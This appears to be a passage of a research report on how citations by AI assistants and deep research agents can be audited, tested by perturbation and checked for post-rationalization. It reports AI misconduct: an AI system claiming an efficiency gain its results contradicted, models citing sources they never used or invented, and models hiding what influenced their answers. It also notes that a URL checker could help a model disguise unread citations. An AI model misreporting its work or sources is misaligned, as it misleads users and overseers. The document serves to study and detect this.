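This is harder with deep research systems, in which one or more AI agents search the web and write a long cited report. Their claims may rest on dozens of pages and on conclusions they reached along the way. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such systems called *claim-level auditability*. Every key claim must link to specific evidence, and an independent reviewer must be able to verify it with far less effort than the system spent producing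 it. The reviewer may use the report, its sources and a structured record, but shouldn't have to rerun the research.

The structured record is a network that connects sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each source entry has an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time, much like the citation record for Norvane. Each link states a relationship, for example that one entry supports or contradicts another, and a link marked as support also carries a strength between 0 and 1. The proposal has four measures:

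- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace all the way back to sources.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

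Suppose a report on Norvane makes 20 claims, of which 18 trace back to sources, so its coverage is 0.90. Of its 24 citations, 18 support their claims, so its soundness is 0.75. Its sources conflict on four points and it mentions only one, so its contradiction transparency is 0.25. Norvane's denial would be one of the conflicts to disclose. A reader who checked only that the claims had sources would think well of the report, even though it leaves out most of the disagreement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, also warns against confusing the presence of a citation with support, and lists contradiction and omitted evidence as separate conditions.

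Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log of actions can't serve this purpose. It records searches, pages and programs, but not which passage supports which claim or how the system dealt with conflicting evidence. Their main example is the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its tasks was to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23 per cent more computation and 18 per cent more time, yet the system still claimed in its paper to have improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but evaluators spent hours working out how the claim had arisen. Running the system again wouldn't have settled this, because the model might have made different choices.

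The argument shows that logs are insufficient, but the proposed network also has a weakness, because if the model writes the reasoning steps, it may confabulate them. Reviewers should treat those steps as further claims and give more weight to source entries that the software recorded.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* is a position paper and reports no trial of its proposal. It recommends checking claims during writing and blocking those that fail. It answers the objection that such checks take money and time by arguing that a short delay is better than hours of later investigation. That is plausible, but the paper has no measurements to support it.

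### Forcing an evidence call

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested a small version of such a block. Qwen3-32B received a table of five candidates and had to name the one that met certain conditions, or answer that the table didn't establish one. A field that could change the answer was marked as not supplied, which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. The model could look up the missing value with a single tool call. In 64 cases, it looked up the value 41 times, answered "not established" twice, and named a candidate without checking 21 times.

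A separate program intercepted those 21 answers. It didn't need to know the correct answer. It tried every permitted value in the empty field, and if the correct answer depended on the value, it fetched the evidence and had the model answer again. The 21 extra calls corrected all 10 wrong answers and left unchanged the 11 that had been right by luck. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64 out of 64, and answers supported by evidence rose from 43 to 64. A check on accuracy alone would have accepted the 11 lucky answers, although the model had no basis for them.

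A larger experiment showed that the evidence itself led the model to withdraw unsupported claims. The model made 33 such claims in 512 responses. It withdrew all 33 when the tool returned evidence against them, and none when the tool returned a reply in the same format with no information. A citation rule should therefore require the passage itself rather than an assurance that the model has checked. A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the value in all 512 of its responses, so the rule would have had nothing to correct.

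The tables were artificial, and each one marked the missing fact. No program can list everything a news site might have reported about Norvane, so a practical rule would need a simpler trigger, such as an incomplete or missing citation record. Bronder also didn't measure how often the rule would require unnecessary checks in ordinary use.

### Whether such rules reward saying less

An assistant can satisfy a strict citation rule by making fewer claims. All ten of Bronder's corrections replaced a named candidate with "not established", and he didn't test whether evidence would also move the model from undue caution to a positive answer. Saxena and colleagues found a similar tension on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. Citing while writing scored 94 per cent for citation correctness but included only 27 per cent of the citations it should have. Adding citations afterwards scored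 75 per cent for correctness and included 74 per cent of them. An operator that rewarded correctness alone would choose the first method, which left out most of the required citations.

Improving support doesn't always reduce matches with the reference answer. When Bohnet and colleagues used an automatic support score to choose the passage in their retrieve-then-read system, the share of attributable answers rose from 65.5 to 71.4 per cent, and the share matching the reference answer rose from 41.1 to 53.3 per cent.

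An operator can also penalize omissions by deciding beforehand which facts an answer should contain and counting the missing ones. *NumTrace* specifies the facts that each question asks for. If a company has properly left a figure out of its filing, the correct answer is that the company didn't report it, but that answer is wrong if the filing contains the figure.

The rule can also allow claims without a source if the assistant labels them as coming from memory. The investor would then still hear about a possible recall, with a warning that the assistant had found no article to support it. If the recall proved false, the assistant could not blame a news site. Some answers will still become more cautious, which is right when the assistant can't produce a passage for a claim that might lead someone to sell shares.

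## Checking that a cited source exists and says what is claimed

A complete citation record can still point to a page that doesn't exist, or to one that doesn't contain the claim. A checker can find this out in five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Decide which claims need a citation.
3. Resolve each cited address, which means finding out whether it leads to a page.
4. Compare that page with the snapshot.
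5. Run the entailment test and record full, partial or no support.

Errors carry forward, because a claim that the checker overlooks at the start never reaches the entailment test.

### Which claims to check

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) carried out most of this procedure on a large scale. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 searches on trending topics, 7,583 of which produced an overview. A language model then split the overviews into about 98,000 single-fact claims, replacing pronouns with names and dropping repeats.

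Two annotators checked this step on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, half of them because they still could not be understood on their own, and none went beyond what the overview said. But the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Someone investigating a particular falsehood should therefore start from the disputed sentence rather than from the model's list of claims.

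The study's rules also excluded statements about the sources themselves. In a dispute about blame, the checker needs to include them, because "a trade site reported the recall" can be false even if the recall happened.

In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 484 professionals from 32 fields to write questions from their own work and then judge how six AI systems had answered them. The experts thought that only 17 to 22 per cent of the claims needed no citation. Systems that retrieved pages before answering gave no citation for 18 per cent of the claims that needed one.

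A missing citation should count as a failure of the citation rule. *ReportBench*, a test of AI research reports described in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), checks uncited statements against the web instead. This check may show whether a statement is true, but not where the assistant got it.

### Whether the address leads to a page

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a simple test for the third step. Its software requests each cited page and, if the request fails, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

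| Result | Probable explanation | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads | The source exists | Compare it with the snapshot |
| The page fails, but the archive has a copy | The page was real and has since gone | Use the snapshot, or the archived copy nearest in date |
| The page fails, and the archive has no copy | The address probably never existed | Look for it in the retrieval log |
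| The site blocks the request | Unknown, often a defence against automated visitors | Open the page by hand |

They applied the test to ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the cited addresses failed to load, and between 3 and 13 per cent had probably never existed. The archive had no copy of any of the failed addresses from four of OpenAI's search models. For OpenAI's deep research system, 10.1 per cent of addresses failed but only 3.5 per cent had probably never existed. The rest were real pages that had gone offline, which suggests the system had found them through an actual search.

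Among deep research systems, 10.7 per cent of addresses were probably invented, compared with 4.8 per cent for ordinary search models. The higher average mostly reflects Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode, which supplied nearly three quarters of the group's addresses and had the highest rate in the study, 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than the average search model.

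Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but they also acknowledge that the archive is incomplete. A real page missing from the archive would count as invented, which pushes the estimates up. Absence from the archive is good evidence that a source never existed, but a retrieval log is better evidence. A wrong address also doesn't prove the assistant read nothing. The researchers suspect that some systems blend the addresses of several retrieved pages, so an assistant could garble the address of an article it had opened. The retrieval log would still show the correct address.

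The researchers then gave three models the test as a tool, so that the models could correct their citations before answering. They report that the share of failing addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final figure for GPT-5.1 looks too low, because the detailed results list 0.6 per cent of its addresses as dead and another 1.8 per cent as probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of each model's addresses. Even so, the improvement is large for an 83-line program.

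However, this tool could make source-blaming harder to detect. A model can use it to find out which addresses load, then keep those citations whether or not it has read the pages. An invented source is easy to expose, but if the model replaces it with a real page it never opened, the substitution can be detected only from the log.

### Whether the page has changed

The fourth step guards against a false accusation. In the AI Overviews study, the judge found support for 89 per cent of claims overall but for only 48 per cent of those in Google's "Climate" category. Most of these searches were for weather forecasts, and the temperatures had changed by the time the researchers' software visited the weather sites, hours or days after Google wrote its summaries. Xu and colleagues treat the low score as a flaw in their measurement. Google may have reported the forecasts correctly, but the researchers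 had no copies of the pages from when it wrote the summaries.

If a cited page has changed since the assistant read it, the checker should test the claim against a snapshot taken at the time of reading and note the change. If there is no snapshot, the checker may have to answer "cannot tell".

Missing text causes the same problem. The study didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, although these made up about 14 per cent of all citations. More than half of the claims the judge marked as contradicted or unmentioned came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 per cent. Pages the judge never saw may therefore have supported some of the claims it marked as failures, and an investigator who treated every failure as a misreported source could accuse the assistant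 unfairly.

### Full, partial and no support

*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses three levels of support, taken from an earlier study of AI search engines. A citation gives full support if it backs every detail of the statement, partial support if it backs some details and leaves others unsupported or contradicts them, and no support if it backs none.

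One example is the statement that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page named the island as the most humid place but didn't give its location, so a human rater marked the support as partial.

When a source supports only part of a claim, the assistant can blame the source only for that part. Suppose the assistant says Norvane recalled its refrigerators because of a faulty compressor, and the cited article announces the recall without giving a cause. If both the recall and the cause are false, the assistant can blame the article for the first error but not the second. If the assistant had split the sentence into two claims, the article would have fully supported the recall claim and given no support to the compressor claim.

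It also helps to distinguish claims that no cited page mentions from claims that a cited page contradicts, as Xu and colleagues do with separate labels. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available from the seller AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. An assistant that blamed its source for the second error would be wrong, because the cited page was correct.

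When an assistant blames a source for a claim, the checker has to test that particular source. Xu and colleagues tested each claim against all the pages its overview cited, which suits a study of whether readers could find support on any of them. But if an assistant blames a trade news site, finding the claim on a different page doesn't support its excuse.

### Citation recall and citation precision

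In 2023 Gao, Yen and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark that computes two widely used scores from these verdicts. A sentence counts as supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together entail it.

**Citation recall = supported sentences ÷ all sentences**

A citation counts as useful if its sentence is supported and the citation isn't superfluous. It is superfluous if it doesn't entail the sentence on its own but the remaining citations together do.

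**Citation precision = useful citations ÷ all citations**

Suppose that the assistant writes ten sentences about Norvane, with eleven citations.

| Sentence | Citations | What the checker finds | Supported sentences | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each | The passage supports the whole sentence | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Two | Each passage supports half of the sentence | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Two | One passage supports the whole sentence, the other is irrelevant | 1 | 1 |
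| 8 | One | The passage announces the recall but gives no cause | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | One | The passage is about warehouse inspections | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None | There is nothing to test | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | | 7 | 8 |

Citation recall is 7/10, or 0.70, and citation precision is 8/11, or about 0.73. Both citations on sentence 6 count, because removing either would leave half the sentence unsupported.

The scores treat sentences 8 and 9 alike, although one adds a detail to a real report and the other misreports its source completely. The scores also depend on the second step of the procedure: if the checker decides that sentence 10 needs no citation and leaves it out, recall rises to 7/9, or 0.78. An assistant could reach a precision of 1.00 by deleting every citation except the one on sentence 1, but its recall would fall to 0.10. An operator should look at both scores, and at the individual verdicts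 when someone disputes a claim.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

People can run the entailment test on ten sentences but can hardly do so on 98,000, so researchers use models as judges and compare a sample of the models' verdicts with those of human raters.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven automatic scores with human ratings of 12,681 pairs of statements and citations. The raters found full support in 52 per cent of the pairs, partial support in 11 per cent and none in 36 per cent. The best score overall was AutoAIS, which comes from a model trained on entailment. When one pair had full support and another had none, AutoAIS was higher for the supported pair about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 82 per cent for full against partial support and 74 per cent for partial support against none. BERTScore, which only measures how similar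 two texts are, did better on the last comparison, at 80 per cent.

Automatic scores are better at catching a completely irrelevant citation than one where the assistant embellishes what the source says. For example, an assistant that cites a real story about a recall but invents the cause may well pass.

ExpertQA compared AutoAIS's verdicts with those of experts and found a different weakness. When AutoAIS judged a claim to be supported, the experts agreed 88 per cent of the time (its precision). But it recognized only 38 per cent of the claims that the experts considered supported (its recall).

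Suppose 70 of 100 claims have full support. A judge with these rates would pass about 30 claims, 27 of them correctly. It would reject about 70, and most of those rejections, 43, would be mistakes.

Malaviya and colleagues give examples of why this happens. In one, the claim was that calcium carbonate raises the pH of swimming-pool water, and the cited passage said that adding alkalis does. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the citation, but AutoAIS rejected it. In another, a sentence about signs of fetal death relied on two sources for different parts, and AutoAIS again found no full support.

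Further training on the experts' verdicts raised recall to 91 per cent and lowered precision to 82 per cent. In the same 100 claims, the retrained judge would wrongly reject only about 6 supported claims, but it would pass about 14 of the 30 unsupported ones, up from 3 or 4. An operator screening answers before release may prefer the stricter original judge, but that judge rejects more supported claims, so it shouldn't decide on its own whether an assistant misreported its source.

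AutoAIS's error rate also varied with the design of the system it was judging. Before the extra training, it recognized 74 per cent of the supported claims from a system that read Google results before answering, but only 17 per cent of those from a system that searched Google for citations after answering. Using it to compare the two designs would have greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

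Newer judges seem better, though researchers have tested them on different tasks. In the AI Overviews study, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning read the full text of the cited pages, and two annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of five labels. They agreed with 98, including all 60 that marked a claim as contradicted, unmentioned or subject to conflict between sources. Weighted by how often each label occurred, the judge's accuracy was 95.6 per cent.

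Twenty verdicts per label is a small sample. A judge that was wrong about one in ten "unmentioned" verdicts would still have about a 12 per cent chance of getting all twenty right. The annotators also worked from the passages the judge had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support elsewhere that the judge overlooked.

Rao and colleagues summarize three other recent results. SemanticCite (2025), which classifies how well a source supports a citation, was 84 per cent accurate. CiteAudit (2026), which looks for fabricated references, was 97 per cent accurate on generated test cases but only 90 per cent accurate on real ones. CiteGuard, first released in 2025, matched passages to the papers they should cite with 68 per cent accuracy, close to the 70 per cent that people achieved. Human raters therefore make mistakes too. Operators should have people review every verdict that would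 decide a dispute, and publish how often the reviewers agree with the automated judge.

### How often deployed systems fail

In an early test reported in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The companies have since replaced the models, so the test is now of historical interest.

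Xu and colleagues found that 11.0 per cent of the claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the pages cited for them. The cited pages did not mention 7.0 per cent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 per cent, and disagreed with one another on 1.4 per cent. Support was highest for health, at 94.8 per cent. Google generally cited credible websites, but the quality of the sources had little relation to the accuracy of the summaries, so better sources alone would not stop the system from misreporting them.

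A test by the AI start-up Oumi appears to contradict this result. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports that Oumi, working for The New York Times, ran 4,326 searches using factual questions from a standard benchmark. More than half of the accurate answers linked to websites that didn't completely support them. Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* says the share rose from 37 per cent with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56 per cent with Gemini 3, but describes it as a share of all answers, not just the accurate ones. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI, which can be wrong.

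Citations in long research reports also failed often. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the specific facts. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but only 39 per cent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations supported the specific facts. A user who clicks on a citation in such a report will usually find a real page about the right subject, which makes it easy to accept the excuse that the page was wrong.

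When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80 to 58 per cent. They attribute this to information overload. The way they assigned citations may also have contributed, because their software applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer reports put more sentences before each link, the software would have checked more claims against pages cited only for other claims.

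Two benchmarks of deep research systems also score citations. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent on DeepResearch Bench (2025). On DRACO (2026), a benchmark of accuracy, completeness and objectivity, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality.

| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Cited addresses | 3–13% probably never existed |
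| Xu and colleagues | Claims, each tested against all the pages its overview cites | 11% unsupported |
| Oumi | Whole answers | 37%, later 56%, not fully supported |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of one claim and one citation | 39–77% passed for commercial models |
| DeepResearch Bench | Citations, assuming that the pages load | 78–94% accurate |
| DRACO | Citation quality of whole reports | 65% for the best system |

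These figures don't give a reliable ranking of the systems, because the choice of unit alone can change a result completely. In the AI Overviews study, 11 per cent of claims were unsupported, but only 42 per cent of overviews had support for every claim. The failure rate by overview is therefore 58 per cent, close to Oumi's 56 per cent. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the questions and judges differed, but the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

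The rule for combining sources matters just as much. Suppose an answer contains ten claims with two links each, and only one of each claim's links supports it. No claim fails under Xu and colleagues' method, but half of the claim-link pairs fail under Onweller and colleagues' method.

Studies also treat broken links differently. If 10 per cent of a system's links are dead and 80 per cent of the working ones support their claims, its accuracy is 80 per cent when the dead links are left out and 72 per cent when they count as failures. The studies also use different kinds of questions and models from different years. A search about a sporting event usually needs less synthesis than a research report. To compare how often two assistants misreport their sources, an evaluator has to run both on the same questions with the same judge.

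### What the check settles

The procedure exposes two of the five things that may have happened when an assistant blames its source. If the Norvane article's address doesn't work, and the article is in neither the archive nor the retrieval log, the assistant has cited a source that doesn't exist. If the archived snapshot shows an article about warehouse inspections rather than a recall, the assistant has misreported its source. In both cases the assistant can't blame the news site for the recall story, though neither finding proves that it meant to deceive.

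A citation can pass the check even if the assistant never opened the page, and only the log can show whether it did. When several agents worked on the answer, the check also can't show which of them introduced an error. Even if the assistant opened the article, it may have produced the recall claim from memory. The entailment test can't detect that, but testers can investigate it by altering text in the sources and seeing whether the answer changes.

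## Testing whether the answer came from the cited source

To detect when a model cites a source it didn't use, testers change the text the model reads and run the model again. They can insert words into a passage, remove the passage or alter its content.

### Right for the wrong reason

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate post-rationalization with a question about the capital of Germany. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) A model that learned the answer in training writes "Berlin" and cites a document that agrees. The reader sees the same output as if the model had taken the answer from that document. A model that chooses citations by matching words might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife.

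The difference matters in a dispute about blame. If the assistant would have announced the Norvane recall without reading the trade site's false article, the article didn't cause the false answer, and removing the site from the search results wouldn't have prevented it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They can't observe the causal effect directly, so they suggest two signs of it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

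They tested for the second sign using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the model again. When they used a random document, the model cited it for that phrase in 12 per cent of cases. The rate was 57 per cent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else.

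These rates cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of runs in which the model repeated the original phrase. They come from one model and one set of questions. The researchers did no comparison runs without a planted phrase. They describe their analysis as limited and ask for tests on more models.

### A replication with a control

In September 2026 Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the missing comparison. Their main test has four steps:

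1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program selects the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence and appends them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again. The program finds the new sentence closest in wording to the original and checks whether it cites the altered passage.
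4. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage when they plant nothing.

**Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)**

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

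The baseline model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Question set | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Same passage with nothing planted | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
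| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The control is zero by design because deleting the four words restores the original input, the researchers set the model to give the same output for the same input, and they had chosen a passage that the original answer didn't cite. The researchers can't say whether RAGTruth's rate is low because it uses web pages, while the other three sets use Wikipedia, or because its answers are longer. A rate from one set of questions therefore shouldn't be treated as a general property of the model.

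Another variant shows why the control matters. The program planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the researchers counted any citation of that passage in the new answer. Because they had picked passages that were already cited, the rate was 100 per cent with nothing planted. With the words planted, it was 79 to 90 per cent. Subtracting the control gives a negative result on all four sets, from −10.4 to −21.1 percentage points. Without the control, the high raw rates would have looked like widespread post-rationalization.

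Counting only citations attached to the sentence in question does show an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points in this variant, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the specific phrase, so this artefact shouldn't explain their 55 per cent.

Their 57 per cent is still far above the 14 per cent in the replication. Part of the gap arises because their figure leaves out runs in which the phrase didn't reappear. If none of the omitted runs cited the altered document, the rate over all runs would be about 36 to 40 per cent. The two studies also used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the planted words, which may account for the rest.

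Neither figure measures how often ordinary citations misstate an answer's origin. In the Joker example, the model may well have taken its first answer from the article about Ledger. The test shows that matching words can redirect a citation, so the citation is weak evidence of origin. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, if the model already knew the answer and was good at finding passages that really support it. Khan and Bhuyan add that once the words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

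Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found related evidence inside the model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed the model's tendency to cite. A name that appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda", had a strong influence. When they made the components that promote citation 20 per cent stronger, more than 90 per cent of missing citations were restored and the answers barely changed. This means that, in this model, the decision to cite is partly separate from the process that produces the answer. The study used a small model and questions about single facts, so the mechanism may differ in larger models and longer reports.

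### Whether training for correct answers helps

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents built from the same Qwen model. Other researchers had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of these rewards depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used.

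The training did not make the citations measurably more faithful. Across the four question sets, Search-R1's attributable rate ranged from 1.2 points below the baseline model's to 4.3 points above it, and ReSearch's from 1.6 points below to 0.8 above. All of these differences could be due to chance. R-Search had a higher rate than the baseline on every set, but only its 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

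The models are small by current standards, and the researchers gave all of them the same fixed passages. That made the comparison fair but stopped the agents from searching, which their developers had trained them to do. Search-R1 output "I don't know" for 42 per cent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 per cent for the baseline, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by another method.

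The researchers suggest including the planting test in training and penalizing a model whose citation follows the planted words. They always planted the words at the end of a passage. Developers should vary the position, because otherwise a model might learn to ignore the last few words of every passage.

### Removing a passage and measuring the difference

Removing a passage from the model's input tests more directly whether the passage caused the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to make it. Its method deletes parts of the input and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the original statement.

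Suppose the assistant had three documents in its input when it wrote that Norvane had recalled 40,000 units. A tester removes one document at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to the same sentence. The figures are invented.

| Documents in the input | Probability of the sentence | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 | – |
| Recall article removed | 0.03 | ln(0.60/0.03) = 3.00 |
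| Inspection article removed | 0.57 | ln(0.60/0.57) = 0.05 |
| Company profile removed | 0.60 | 0 |

The sentence is 20 times less likely without the recall article, so the answer depended on that article. The other two documents made little or no difference.

This simple version needs a separate run for every source, which takes a lot of computation when each sentence counts as a source. ContextCite instead removes a random set of sentences in each run. It then fits a formula that predicts the statement's probability from the sentences that remain. The formula gives each sentence a weight, and most of the weights are set to zero. In one example, ContextCite needed 32 runs for an input of 98 sentences. In tests on two small models, it matched or beat the alternatives with 32 runs, including methods based on how similar a source is to the statement.

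Removing a source can also show that a claim came from it even if the assistant misreported what it said. If the assistant misreads the inspection article as a recall notice, an entailment test finds no support for the recall claim, but removing the article may make the assistant much less likely to make that claim. The assistant would then be right that the claim came from the article, even though the article didn't report a recall.

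An operator who can't obtain a model's probabilities can still have it answer several times. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models pieces of information that each pointed to a particular answer. If a model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked four more times. They counted the information as influential if the answer came back at most once, and as not influential if it came back three or four times. If it came back twice, they left the case unscored.

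*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on the visibility of sources in AI answers, lists several details that a tester has to settle in advance. Deleting a source may move later ones forward, while replacing it with filler text may itself influence the model. The tester also needs a rule for handling copies of the same source. And the test has to measure whether the answer changes, because deleting a source can automatically remove its citation without changing anything else.

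Removing a document from an agent's search results can change every later search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a test that deletes one document from the results of one search and restarts the agent from that point, using the log of everything before it. The test repeats this for each of the ten documents shown at each search. A tester who does the same should also restart the agent with nothing removed, because a model whose output is partly random may take a different path anyway.

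Some tools need less computation, but they check only whether a source supports the answer. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, consider ContextCite too computationally demanding for everyday use and train small models to pick out supporting sentences once an answer is written. Highlighting these sentences helped people check answers faster and more accurately. However, the method can't detect when a source supports the answer but the model didn't use it.

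### When removal misses a source

When two sources say the same thing, the influence of either one can be hard to detect. Suppose a second news site had copied the Norvane recall story and both versions were in the input. Removing either one would lower the probability only from 0.60 to 0.57, because the model could rely on the other. Removing both would lower it to 0.03. A tester who removed one article at a time would wrongly conclude that the assistant had used neither.

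ContextCite partly avoids this because its random removals sometimes take out both copies. With these figures, a formula fitted to every combination would give the two articles equal weight. That would show their joint influence, but not whether the model drew on one, the other or both. A tester can check whether the answer depended on retrieved text at all by using the entailment test to find every passage that makes the claim, then removing them all together.

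A similar problem arises when the model could have answered from memory. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.95 with the recall article and 0.93 without it. The log-probability drops by only 0.02, so the article looks unused. That result is correct if the question is whether the assistant would have made the claim anyway. But the model may still have taken the number from the article when it was available, and relied on memory only when it was removed. Zhou and colleagues say that "non-influential" means no measured change in the answer, and doesn't rule out some internal reliance.

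A tester can learn more by changing 40,000 to 30,000 in every copy of the article and asking again. If the assistant says 30,000, it takes the number from the text when the text is available. If it still says 40,000, it is probably relying on memory. An answer that changes with the text is the other sign of faithfulness that Wallat and colleagues proposed but did not test. An assistant may pass the alteration test and fail the removal test, so a tester should report both results.

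### Why not simply ask the model?

The reasoning that models write before they answer often leaves out information that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

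Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading commercial models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, and compared these lines with the results of removal tests. They used *balanced accuracy*, which averages how often a model names information that mattered and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 named an influential suggestion in only 10 per cent of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17 per cent. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also named 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

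These eleven models were tested mainly on user suggestions, so their scores for retrieved passages could differ. The researchers also trained four smaller open models on the results of their own removal tests, which raised balanced accuracy on user suggestions to between 0.85 and 0.90. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, one of these models improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Many of its statements are still wrong, and the researchers advise rerunning the model without the information when the stakes are high.

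### "My training data was wrong"

If the assistant repeats the recall claim after a tester has removed every retrieved article, it can no longer blame the news site, but it may blame its training data instead. The tester can't use a retrieval log to check this excuse, because the log covers only what the software fetched for the conversation. The removal test shows that the model could produce the claim without the articles, but not whether it learned the claim from a false document, combined several true ones badly or made it up.

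The training data's cutoff date gives a partial check. If the developer stopped collecting data in January 2026, no training document can have reported on a recall in March 2026. The model could still have garbled a report of an older recall, perhaps by another company.

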